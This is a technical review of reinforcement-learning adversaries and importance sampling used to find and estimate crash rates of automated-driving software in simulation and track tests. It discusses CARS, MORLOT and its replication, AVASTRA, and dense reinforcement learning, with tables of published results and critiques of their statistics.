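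The CARS method first picks the adversary from the surrounding vehicles. It scores each vehicle at every step on 13 features, such as distance and closing speed, and switches adversary only if another vehicle scores highest for several consecutive steps. A diffusion model generates the adversary's movements by gradually removing noise. Proximal policy optimisation then adjusts that model, with rewards for approaching the automated car and for hitting it, and a penalty for taking long.

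Xiao and colleagues tested a research planner in urban scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, and compared CARS with three other generators. The other generators' collision totals in the table were calculated from the published numbers of attributable collisions.

| Method | Collisions | Attributable to the software | Time steps with physically implausible movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | about 410 | 7.3% | 36.4% |
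| Bezier-CAT | about 570 | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Engineers would thus have learned little about the planner from more than nine in ten of STRIVE's collisions. The figure for SafeSim is based on only 29 collisions, so its true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 62%, which is still well below the rate for CARS.

The share of collisions counted as avoidable depends on the reference driver. A Japanese model of a careful driver would have avoided 79.7% of the CARS collisions, and a driver following Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would have avoided 97.1%. All three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. When Xiao and colleagues used the same adversary without retraining, the main rate fell to 76.4% on Chinese motorways and 57.5% on a German roundabout. Part of the reason is that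 the reference driver can brake but not steer, which is a handicap on a roundabout. Steering could therefore have avoided some collisions that count as unavoidable. On the other hand, the replay keeps the adversary's path fixed, although a real driver might react to a car that brakes earlier.

The reward formula used by Xiao and colleagues has no term for attribution, although they describe the training objective as attribution-aware. The high attribution rate seems to come from realistic movement and sustained approaches, which leave time to brake. It also depends on the planner. In 129 of the 362 attributable collisions, the reference driver would have needed only comfortable braking, so the planner failed in easy situations. If the software drove as well as the reference driver, the attribution rate would be zero by definition, however good the adversary. The rate can therefore be used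 to rank adversaries only if they are tested against the same software.

A cruder safeguard is to restrict where the adversary may appear. AVASTRA, a method that adds vehicles and pedestrians to a simulated drive, sets their starting distance according to their size and speed so that the software has time to react. In *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024) report that these rules reduced the number of collisions excluded as unavoidable from 4.4 to 2.2 and raised the number counted from 9.0 to 18.9. However, the researchers also exclude every collision in which another road user hits the car from the side or from behind. This would discard a rear-end collision even if the software caused it by braking needlessly.

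### Falsification in two traffic scenarios

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, use an adversary that succeeds only if it causes an accident among the vehicles behind it while staying safe itself, so it can't succeed by ramming them. It observes the traffic as 346 numbers from simulated laser scanners and controls its acceleration and steering continuously. The vehicles under test use adaptive cruise control with a lane-changing rule.

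Chang and colleagues trained the adversary with soft actor-critic, a method that learns a policy and a value function together and rewards varied behaviour. They compared it with the cross-entropy method, which samples parameters for a prepared manoeuvre, then samples more often near the ones that worked best.

| | Failures per 1,000 samples | Seconds per simulation | Failures per hour of simulation |
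|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon, cross-entropy | 527.75 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single-lane platoon, soft actor-critic | 103.75 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane highway, cross-entropy | 117.75 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane highway, soft actor-critic | 154.75 | 7.2 | 77 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if each sample is one simulation. On the highway, the learned adversary caused 31% more failures per sample, but cross-entropy caused two and a half times as many per hour. In the platoon, where an adversary needs little more than sudden braking to cause a failure, the prepared manoeuvre did best on both measures.

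The learned adversary's crashes on the highway were more severe, with an average risk score of 0.40 compared with 0.23. The evidence on variety is mixed. In the platoon, the learned adversary did better on both measures of how evenly the failures were spread, but on the highway it did better on only one. Chang and colleagues think its main advantage is that it doesn't need the prepared manoeuvre. That could matter when nobody knows what manoeuvre to prepare, but these two scenarios don't test this.

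### MORLOT

None of these comparisons shows whether learning does better than chance. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2023) compared the two and reported that learning did clearly better. The paper's method, MORLOT, tested TransFuser, at the time the highest-ranked publicly available driving system on the CARLA simulator's leaderboard. TransFuser drove a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, and had to meet six requirements: keep its lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid static objects, reach its destination in time, and obey traffic lights.

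The state has 19 variables, which describe the automated car, a vehicle ahead of it, a pedestrian, rain, fog and light. At each step, MORLOT picks one of 17 small changes, such as raising the throttle of the vehicle ahead by 0.1 or adding a little fog. For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, and 1,000,000 when the violation occurs. MORLOT keeps a separate Q-table for each requirement. At each step, it uses the table for the not-yet-violated requirement with the highest latest reward, on the assumption that this requirement is closest to being violated.

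Each method had ten four-hour attempts on each route. On all three routes, MORLOT found violations of significantly more requirements than random search and two evolutionary methods did. A randomly chosen MORLOT attempt did better than a randomly chosen random-search attempt at least 91% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference was clearest for collisions with other vehicles. MORLOT found at least one in all ten attempts on the straight road, all ten on the left turn and two of the ten on the right turn. Random search found none in 30 attempts.

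### The replication

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison using the published code in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They kept the three routes and the four-hour budget but doubled the repetitions to 20. They also found an initially undocumented setting in the code that determines how the program detects violations.

The simulator's sensors write each collision and lane departure to a file. A setting, on by default, makes the program read this file after every step and then delete it. This suits MORLOT, but random search reads the file only at the end of a run, so it has to rely on the distances between objects instead. The program measures those distances from the centres of the objects' collision boxes, so a distance can stay above zero while two boxes overlap. As a result, many collisions were not counted for random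 search but were counted for MORLOT.

Giamattei and colleagues ran random search both ways. The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour repetition.

| | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All violations** | | | |
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random search, sensors counted | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random search, distances only | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |
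| **Collisions with the vehicle ahead** | | | |
| MORLOT | 1.40 | 9.60 | 0.60 |
| Random search, sensors counted | 1.50 | 9.20 | 0.45 |
| Random search, distances only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The apparent advantage of reinforcement learning came from the test oracle. When the oracle used only distances, random search again found no vehicle collisions, as in the original study. When the oracle also used the sensors, random search did not differ significantly from MORLOT in how many requirements it violated or how quickly it violated them.

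The two evolutionary methods in the original study also produced no vehicle collisions in any attempt. The same handicap could explain this, but the replication did not rerun either method.

### Why MORLOT learned nothing

Q-learning depends on returning to known states. Giamattei and colleagues counted the rows in MORLOT's tables and found that the number grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so nearly every state was new. In a new state, the table has no learned values for choosing one action over another. In their later experiment with a single requirement, the Q-learning program's choices were spread evenly over the 17 actions, as random choices would be.

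Ul Haq and colleagues describe a coarser state, with positions on a 10-by-10 grid and speeds rounded to one decimal place, but the code that Giamattei and colleagues examined joined the continuous values into one long string. Even the coarser state might have had too many possible values to explore. With the step sizes in the original paper, rain, fog and light alone have 41 × 41 × 61 = 102,541 combinations. A simulation took about five minutes, so four hours allow about 48 runs of at most 2,500 steps each, or 120,000 steps in total. That is just enough to visit each combination of weather and light once, even if positions and speeds are ignored.

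The rewards also misled the learner. No method made the car hit a static object on these routes, but such objects are always fairly near the road, so the reward for approaching them averaged 6.8, the third highest of the five distance-based rewards. The rewards for the vehicle ahead and the pedestrian were higher, and on the straight road those two were also the easiest to hit. Once MORLOT had achieved those collisions, it used the rest of its budget on the static objects. The reward for keeping the car from its destination was also flawed, because it fell steadily as the car drove, almost regardless of what the adversary did.

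### A deep Q-network on the same routes

Giamattei and colleagues then tested reinforcement learning under more favourable conditions. They used a deep Q-network, restricted it to one requirement at a time, and ended each run once the relevant violation occurred. For collisions with the vehicle ahead, they also ended the run if the automated car overtook that vehicle. They again tested each method 20 times per route, for four hours each time.

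The network caused about twice as many collisions with the vehicle ahead as random search did on the straight road and the right turn. On the straight road, it also reached its first collision an hour earlier on average. On the left turn, it caused significantly fewer collisions than random search. Plain Q-learning was still no better than random search on any route, even with a single requirement.

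On the left turn, the reward encouraged the wrong behaviour. The adversary controls the vehicle ahead and receives a reward of 1/distance at each step, so it learned to steer that vehicle close to the automated car, and the distance between them shrank over the four hours. But most collisions on this route occur when the vehicle ahead hits an obstacle at the start of the bend and comes to rest partly in the lane. Random actions mostly cancel out, so the vehicle goes straight on and hits the obstacle.

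The discount factor probably made this worse. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000,000 is worth about 5,000 at 50 steps away and 27 at 100 steps away. A steady reward of 12 per step, about the average MORLOT received for this requirement, adds up to 120 after discounting. A collision more than about 85 steps away is therefore worth less than staying close.

The next table shows how the network compared with random search for each of the three requirements that Giamattei and colleagues tried.

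| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the vehicle ahead | More violations | Fewer | More |
| Avoid the pedestrian | Fewer | No significant difference | Fewer |
| Keep the lane | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The network beat random search in two of the nine comparisons and lost in three. Giamattei and colleagues interpret these results as showing that learning helps where random search rarely succeeds. Random search caused about eleven vehicle collisions per repetition on the left turn, where the network lost, but only about one on the straight road and fewer than that on the right turn. The pedestrian results give this interpretation some support, since the network did best on the left turn, where random search hit the pedestrian least often. Lane departures were too rare to add much evidence.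 On the right turn, for instance, the network caused a departure in two of 20 repetitions and random search in none.

The network found more violations on two routes, but not more kinds of fault. On both routes, it had learned to drive the vehicle ahead into obstacles on the right, so that the vehicle blocked part of the lane and TransFuser failed to avoid it. Engineers would need only one of these crashes to see the problem.

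Giamattei and colleagues suggest describing positions relative to the automated car, so that the same situation further along the road counts as the same state. They also recommend larger actions, such as "change lane" or "overtake", or holding each action for several steps, because a throttle change of 0.1 has almost no visible effect by itself. A reward based on the probability of a collision could replace one based only on distance.

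### When training repays its runs

AVASTRA follows several of these suggestions. It holds each action for six seconds, chooses among 45 larger actions and bases its reward on an estimated collision probability. It also uses two networks, one to choose actions and one to evaluate them, because a single deep Q-network tends to overestimate the value of its choices. Nguyen and colleagues report that AVASTRA found 1.9 to 3.8 times as many collisions as random search in tests of the Apollo driving software on four simulated roads.

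Those figures come from 15 test episodes, after 750 episodes of training. Random search needs no training, so a fair comparison would let it use those 750 episodes as well. If random search causes p collisions per episode and the trained adversary causes q, the adversary catches up after N episodes, where

N = T · p / (q − p)

and T is the number of training episodes.

| Road | Collisions, random search | Collisions, AVASTRA | Episodes needed to catch up |
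|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 273 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 18.9 | 300 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 11.6 | 609 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 820 |

The calculation leaves out collisions during training, which engineers can also use, so it somewhat understates the benefit of AVASTRA. But it also leaves out the runs used to choose the settings. Holding actions for four seconds instead of six cut the number of collisions to about a tenth, and lowering the reward for a collision from 7.5 to 1 cut the number from 13.4 to 2.7. Anyone who applies the method to new software may have to find such values again, and each attempt would require another training period. If a policy still worked on later versions of the software, the same tuning and training could serve several versions.

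Reinforcement learning is most useful when failures are rare but near misses reliably point towards them. Suppose random search makes the software fail once in 100,000 runs, and 10,000 training runs produce an adversary that makes it fail once in 100. Random search would find only 0.1 failures on average in those 10,000 runs, so the adversary would catch up after about ten runs of its own. But because random actions cause so few failures, the learner would probably have none to learn from at the start of training. It would have to rely entirely on intermediate rewards such as distance or collision probability, which can lead it away from the failures, as in the left turn. If a few dozen random runs already produce failures, training is a poor use of test runs.

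### When the search finds nothing

A search may find no failure because the software is safe, or because the search learned nothing, learned the wrong thing, or lacked the actions that would cause a failure. In the MORLOT experiments, random search never made the car hit a static object in 20 repetitions per route. That is about 960 five-minute runs on each route, so the failure-free formula puts the collision rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound is valid for randomly disturbed runs on the same route and does not extend to traffic. MORLOT also caused no such collisions, but that supports a similar conclusion only because its choices were more or less random.

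A learner that has settled on a policy provides no such bound. If Giamattei and colleagues had run only the deep Q-network on the left turn, they would have seen fewer collisions than random search produces and might have thought the software safer there than it is. Testers can look for signs of trouble in the training records. If the learner's choices remain evenly spread, it has learned nothing, and if the distance shrinks while collisions don't increase, the reward is probably training it toward the wrong behaviour.

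With extra runs, testers can make two further checks. They can compare the search with random search, using the same budget and test oracle for both. They can also plant a known fault in the software, such as a half-second delay in braking, and see whether the search finds it. If the search misses the planted fault, then finding no failures in the original software means little. Finding the planted fault is evidence that the search can find faults of that kind, but not different ones, such as failing to detect a motorcycle at dusk.

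## Reinforcement learning that estimates a crash rate with fewer tests

An adversary creates dangerous situations more often than real drivers do. To estimate a crash rate from these runs, a tester has to know how much more often each situation occurs and give the resulting crashes proportionally less weight. This is called importance sampling. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines it with reinforcement learning. The learner sets how often the surrounding vehicles do something dangerous, and the weights correct for this. In simulation, the method needed roughly 940 to 2,400 times fewer runs than ordinary testing to reach the same precision.

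### Importance sampling

Let x be everything the other vehicles do in one run, and p(x) its probability in ordinary traffic. The indicator 1_A(x) equals 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate per run is

μ = Σ 1_A(x) · p(x)

summed over all possible x. Ordinary testing draws runs from p and takes the share that crash. Importance sampling draws them from another distribution, q, in which dangerous behaviour is more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

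μ = Σ 1_A(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · q(x)

This is an average over runs drawn from q in which each crash counts as W(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. After n runs, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ 1_A(xᵢ) · W(xᵢ)

Statisticians call W the likelihood ratio. The simulator can compute it because it controls the other vehicles. If every run starts from an ordinary traffic situation, u(k) is what the vehicles do at step k and s(k) is the situation at that step, then

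W(x) = Π p(u(k) | s(k)) / q(u(k) | s(k))

Steps at which the vehicles behave as they would in ordinary traffic contribute a factor of 1, so only the altered steps change the product. The driving software responds in the same way under both distributions, so its behaviour cancels out and the tester doesn't need to know how it works.

Suppose one in 1,000 cut-ins is tight, and the software crashes in one in 100 of the tight ones and in no others. The true crash rate is one in 100,000. A tester who makes half of all cut-ins tight gives each tight one a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 are tight and about 50 crash, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. Ordinary testing would probably produce no crashes in 10,000 runs.

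The estimate is correct on average only if q(x) > 0 for every x that can occur in traffic and end in a crash. The sampler can leave out harmless runs because they add nothing to the sum. But if it can never produce a particular crash, the estimate will omit that crash no matter how many runs are done.

How quickly the estimate settles depends on the variance of a single run's contribution,

σ² = E_q[1_A(x) · W(x)²] − μ²

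A perfect sampler would produce only crashes, each in proportion to how often it occurs in traffic. Every run would then have the weight μ, the crash rate itself, so one run would give the exact answer. Building it would require knowing all the crashes beforehand, so testers approximate it by predicting which situations are dangerous, usually with a simple model of a driver.

### How many runs a given precision takes

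Feng and colleagues stop testing when the relative half-width falls to 0.3. This is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate, so at 0.3 the interval extends 30% to either side. For ordinary testing and a small crash rate, the number of runs needed for a relative half-width h is

n ≈ (z/h)² / μ

where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. With h = 0.3 this is about 30/μ, enough runs to see about 30 crashes. In their basic experiment, a simulated automated vehicle drives 400 metres on a two-lane highway and crashes in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of runs. Ordinary testing therefore takes about 190 million runs. That is 13 times as many as the failure-free formula requires at 90% confidence, because measuring a rate takes more evidence than showing that it lies below a limit.

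With importance sampling, the required number of runs becomes (z/h)² · σ²/μ², so a sampler that halves the variance halves the number of runs. Testers have to estimate σ² from the same runs as the crash rate, so the half-width can be misleading. Some studies omit even this, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises work that reports failure rates without any indicator of their statistical validity.

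### Learning only from critical moments

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, each surrounding vehicle chooses one of 33 actions every tenth of a second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations. The choice almost never affects whether a crash follows, so a learner that trains on every moment receives mostly noise, and the few informative moments hardly influence it.

Dense reinforcement learning removes the uninformative moments from the training data. Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if every action available in it leads to the same expected return, v. In such a state, the average contribution to the policy gradient is

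v · Σ π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) = v · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = v · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. In any single run, however, the contribution is usually not zero, so leaving these states out removes noise without changing the average gradient.

Feng and colleagues prove that the reduced gradient has the same average as the full one and never a larger variance. If critical and uncritical states contribute equally noisy terms, the fraction of variance left is no larger than the fraction of states kept. For example, if 0.7% of states are critical, at least 99.3% of the variance disappears. Feng and colleagues justify this assumption for the start of training, when the network's values are still random. Later, the critical states probably contribute more than their share of the variance, so the reduction should be smaller.

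Nobody can check the strict definition for every state, so Feng and colleagues use a criticality measure that estimates whether a crash could happen within about a second. It errs on the side of including too many states. The theorem would not apply if the measure left out a truly critical state.

Training also links each critical state directly to the next. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the automated car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle moved into the car's path from behind. Removing the 28 uncritical steps in between lets the learner connect the crash to the cut-in in a single step.

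Feng and colleagues first tested dense learning on an adversary that only had to cause crashes. The adversary controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise. Dense learning discarded 80.5% of the runs completely and, in total, 99.3% of the steps. Proximal policy optimisation learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, but made no progress when it trained on all the data.

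### A reward built from the weights

To estimate a crash rate, the network sets only the probability ε that the most dangerous nearby vehicle carries out the manoeuvre that would challenge the automated car most. The criticality measure identifies both the vehicle and the manoeuvre. If the vehicle doesn't carry out the manoeuvre, it acts as in ordinary traffic, as all the others do throughout. Altering only one vehicle keeps the weights manageable, because altering many at every step would make each weight a product of many uneven factors.

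The reward comes directly from the variance. Because μ is fixed, the learner has to minimise E[1_A · W²] under its own policy π. If a different policy b collects the training data, the same quantity can be written as an average over that policy's runs:

Σ 1_A · p²/q_π = Σ 1_A · (p/q_π) · (p/q_b) · q_b = E_b[1_A · W_π · W_b]

The reward for a run is the negative of the term inside the average:

r(x) = −1_A(x) · W_π(x) · W_b(x)

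A run without a crash scores zero, and every crash brings a penalty. The penalty for a crash is smaller if the learner's policy makes that crash more likely, because this lowers W_π. The policy can't make every outcome more likely at once, so it scores best by favoring the crashes that contribute most to the crash rate in traffic. Feng and colleagues rescale this reward and limit it to between −100 and 100. Once the penalty for a crash reaches that limit, it stays the same even if the policy makes the crash less likely still.

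If the learner collected its own training data, it could also avoid the penalty by no longer producing the crash. The crash would then disappear from the data, and nothing in the data would indicate that it was missing. Feng and colleagues therefore collect the data with a separate, fixed policy. At critical moments, this policy carries out the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 0.01 and otherwise behaves like ordinary traffic. They report that other small values, such as 0.05 or 0.1, also work.

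A second theorem shows that the best policy for collecting data samples in proportion to q*²/q_π, where q* is the ideal sampling distribution and q_π is the current policy's. It therefore samples most heavily the crashes that the current policy samples too rarely. Because q* is unknown, the fixed policy used to collect data is a compromise.

Feng and colleagues also trained a version of the sampler on data it generated itself (on-policy training). This version underestimated the crash rate, even though the number of crashes had risen during training. The version trained on data from the fixed policy gave an estimate that agreed with ordinary testing.

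### Results on simulated highways and a roundabout

The table shows how many runs the method needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3, excluding training runs. The last column is the number of runs multiplied by their length.

| Highway run | Ordinary runs | Runs with trained traffic | Reduction | Distance with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times | 36,000 km |
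| 400 m, three lanes | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times | 18,000 km |
| 2 km, two lanes | 48 million | 24,000 | 2,000 times | 48,000 km |
| 2 km, three lanes | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 times | 34,000 km |
| 4 km, two lanes | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 times | 52,000 km |
| 4 km, three lanes | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times | 18,000 km |
| 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times | 45,000 km |

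The number of runs falls from 91,000 to 1,800 as the runs get longer, but the distance shows no such decline. The reduction factor or the distance is therefore a better basis for comparing methods than the number of runs.

At a German roundabout with heavy traffic, the method needed 3,760 runs instead of 8.91 million, about 2,370 times fewer. It also accurately estimated the crash rate of a second simulated vehicle, about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing, although Feng and colleagues hadn't retrained the traffic for that vehicle.

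In the basic experiment, the trained traffic made the vehicle crash in 0.321% of runs, about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic. To correct for this, each crash was given a weight, which averaged 1/20,000. Because the weights were uneven, the method reduced the number of runs by a factor of only about 2,000. With equal weights, about 30 crashes, or some 9,000 runs, would have given the required precision. The method actually needed 91,000 runs, which included about 290 crashes.

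To check the results, Feng and colleagues carried out 234 million ordinary runs, and the overall crash rate and the mix of crash types agreed within the precision of the comparison. But at 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per run, those runs contain only about 37 crashes, enough to determine the overall rate to within about 27% at 90% confidence. A crash type that makes up 5% of the total would have appeared about twice, so the comparison could hardly show whether the method estimated its frequency correctly.

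### The track tests

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan. One was a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility, and the other was the urban course at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. The surrounding vehicles were virtual, and the car received their positions by radio instead of detecting them.

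The estimates reached the required precision after about 156 tests on the highway and 117 at Mcity, whereas ordinary testing would have taken 25 million and 21 million. These reductions, by factors of about 160,000 and 180,000, are far larger than those in the simulations. But the tests used simplified traffic, because Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 loops with the full traffic models, which was too many for an academic group. They replaced the models with randomised versions of two standard formulas, one for following another vehicle and one for changing lanes.

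The small numbers of tests also mean that crashes must have been common. Even with equal weights, about one test in six would have to end in a crash to reach this precision in 156 tests, and about one in five to reach it in 117. In the basic simulation, one test in 312 ended in a crash. The track tests show that the method can run with a real car, but their crash rates and reduction factors apply to simplified traffic.

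Published summaries mixed the simulation and track-test results. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives a factor of one thousand in its headline, but its text reports that the system can cut test miles by 99.99%, a factor of ten thousand. The simulations support reductions of 99.89% to 99.96%, and only the track tests exceed 99.99%.

### What "unbiased" means

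Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that the estimates have the same average as ordinary testing in their simulated traffic. How well the estimates match crash rates on real roads depends on p, the model of ordinary traffic. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator for this kind of testing, likewise notes that an accurate crash rate requires traffic representative of real driving.

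Any error in p also makes the weights wrong. If real drivers make tight cut-ins in two of every 1,000 cases instead of one, the estimate in the earlier example is half the true rate. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, and more runs don't reduce it.

The traffic model also leaves out much of what happens on roads. Feng and colleagues varied two of the six layers in a scheme for classifying driving conditions, road geometry and moving objects, and the only moving objects in these experiments were other vehicles. Their estimates therefore don't cover rain, darkness or roadworks. They suggest adding other layers by collecting more driving data, but the data would need to show how often each condition occurs and how people drive in it.

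In a later project, some of the same researchers try to match the traffic model to real crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. An optimisation program then adjusts how often different human errors occur until the simulated mix of crash types is as close as possible to the real one. Each adjustment can at most double or halve a frequency, and the program reruns the simulation after each round.

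*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The procedure tunes the model to crash statistics, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. The match also concerns crashes between human drivers. Two traffic models could produce the same number of rear-end crashes from different gaps and speeds, and an automated car might handle one model's traffic well and the other's badly.

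Liu and colleagues used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware. They ran about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, which took 936 hours of computing, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They gave the software the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them.

This is a much higher rate than the 2023 track tests imply. If ordinary testing would have taken 21 million tests at Mcity, the older version of Autoware crashed in about 1.4 of every million tests. However, one rate is per test and the other is per mile. The change of software may explain part of the gap, but the traffic models also changed, and neither estimate separates the two effects.

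A crash rate this high also makes importance sampling less necessary. At 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulation would reach a relative half-width of 0.3 after about 10,000 miles, compared with 10 million at the human rate. The Autoware result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on road-ready software.

The crash rate doesn't reflect every fault the tests uncovered. When another vehicle strayed slightly into a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other. If nothing hits the stopped car, the run counts as one without a crash. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

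### Crashes that the sampler neglects

The condition q(x) > 0 guarantees that the estimate would be correct on average if it were repeated endlessly. But a tester makes one estimate from a limited number of runs, and those runs will usually miss a crash that has a tiny but positive chance of being sampled.

Suppose the software in the cut-in example also hits every motorcycle that cuts in at dusk about 40 metres ahead, and one in 10,000 cut-ins is of this kind. The true crash rate is then 11 in 100,000. If the sampler has learned to favour tight cut-ins and produces such a motorcycle only once in a million runs, 10,000 runs have a 99% chance of including none. The tester then sees about 50 crashes in tight cut-ins, calculates a relative half-width of 23% and stops with an estimate of one in 100,000, which is one eleventh of the true rate. In the remaining 1% of cases, such a motorcycle usually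 appears once, with a weight of 100, and the estimate is about 90 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but hardly any single one is close to the true rate.

The relative half-width does not reveal the problem in the first case, because a crash that never appears adds nothing to the measured variance. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can occur even when the sampler produces the rare event more often. In Feng and colleagues' on-policy experiment, crashes likewise became more frequent while the estimated rate came out too low.

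Samplers that adapt to the crashes they have already found are especially prone to this. The cross-entropy method is a common example, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends it to sequences of decisions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested adaptive samplers on a problem with only two variables and three separate failure regions. A sampler that concentrated too tightly on the failures it had found missed the third region, and its estimate of the failure probability was clearly biased. A sampler that kept more probability far from its centre did better. A traffic simulation has hundreds or thousands of variables, too many to plot the failure regions and check whether the sampler missed one.

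A test of a commercial lorry illustrates why a sampling method that often produces crashes may be a poor basis for estimating a crash rate. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) added errors to the lorry's perceived position of a vehicle cutting in. The lorry never crashed in 2,000 runs with randomly drawn errors. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a diffusion model to generate errors that lead to crashes, caused a crash in 3.1%.

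Neither percentage is a crash rate, and Warner and colleagues don't present them as one. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat a single pattern, while the diffusion model found more varied crashes that were also much more likely under the assumed sensor errors. A rate calculated only from the adaptive stress testing runs would probably have given their crashes almost no weight and left out the more likely ones. The 2,000 ordinary runs had no crashes, so by the failure-free formula the crash rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, for this scenario and the assumed errors.

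Subset simulation estimates a rare failure rate without a stand-in vehicle. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones, such as coming within 5 metres, then within 2 metres given that the gap was already below 5, and then crashing. Six stages that each have a probability of about one in ten give a crash rate of about one in a million, and each stage needs only a moderate number of runs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, describes a version that learns the traffic distribution from real data and generates increasingly dangerous variations of the most dangerous runs so far. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables are a major limitation. Like a guided search, the method depends on near misses leading towards crashes.

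Another possible safeguard is a stricter confidence bound, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes one that holds for a limited number of samples. Classical bounds of this kind require a known upper limit on the weights, which a tester can guarantee only by keeping the sampler close enough to ordinary traffic.

### Several stand-in vehicles

The sampler favors situations that are dangerous for its stand-in. A poor stand-in does less harm here than in methods that replace runs with predictions, such as *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), which uses a trained model to evaluate untested scenarios. In importance sampling, the stand-in affects only which scenarios are run, and the outcomes still come from the software under test. But if the stand-in copes well with a situation in which the software crashes, the sampler will not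 favor that situation.

In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) built a sampler around a cautious driver model and used it to test a less cautious one in a simulated overtaking scenario with three vehicles. The estimated crash rate didn't converge to the rate that ordinary testing gave, probably because the sampler left out situations that were dangerous only for the less cautious driver.

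Their remedy is to combine three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles. Each one predicts Q(s, a), the probability of a crash if the other vehicles take action a in situation s. The sampler for that stand-in chooses actions in proportion to

p(a | s) · Q(s, a)

so it favours actions that are both common in traffic and dangerous. Mixing the three samplers covers any crash that at least one stand-in predicts. With equal shares, the estimates for all three test vehicles converged to the rates from ordinary testing.

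Giving every stand-in an equal share wastes test runs on those that don't resemble the vehicle under test, so Yang and colleagues adjust the shares during testing. They use a form of dense reinforcement learning to estimate the vehicle's crash probabilities, concentrating on situations where these differ most from the stand-ins' predictions. They then use a least-squares fit to find the mixture of stand-ins that best matches the estimates, and stop adjusting when the shares settle.

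| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 123 million | 70.1 million | 157 million |
| Runs with equal shares | 4.46 million | 1.94 million | 5.74 million |
| Runs with adjusted shares | 2.78 million | 1.52 million | 3.67 million |
| Extra runs to adjust the shares | 38,000 | 49,000 | 35,000 |

The adjustment saved 22% to 38% of the runs and required at most about 3% extra runs. Before counting those extra runs, the method needed 43 to 46 times fewer runs than ordinary testing. This reduction is far smaller than the 2,000-fold reduction that Feng and colleagues reported, though the scenarios differ too much for a direct comparison.

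The experiment also favoured the method, because vehicle 1 was identical to one of the stand-ins and vehicle 2 was a recalibrated version of the same driver model. Only vehicle 3, trained with reinforcement learning, was a different kind of driver. The adjustment can also undo some of the protection that comes from using several stand-ins. For vehicle 1, it raised the share of the matching stand-in to 95% and cut the other two to 3% and 2%, so the sampler would rarely produce a crash that only those two predict.

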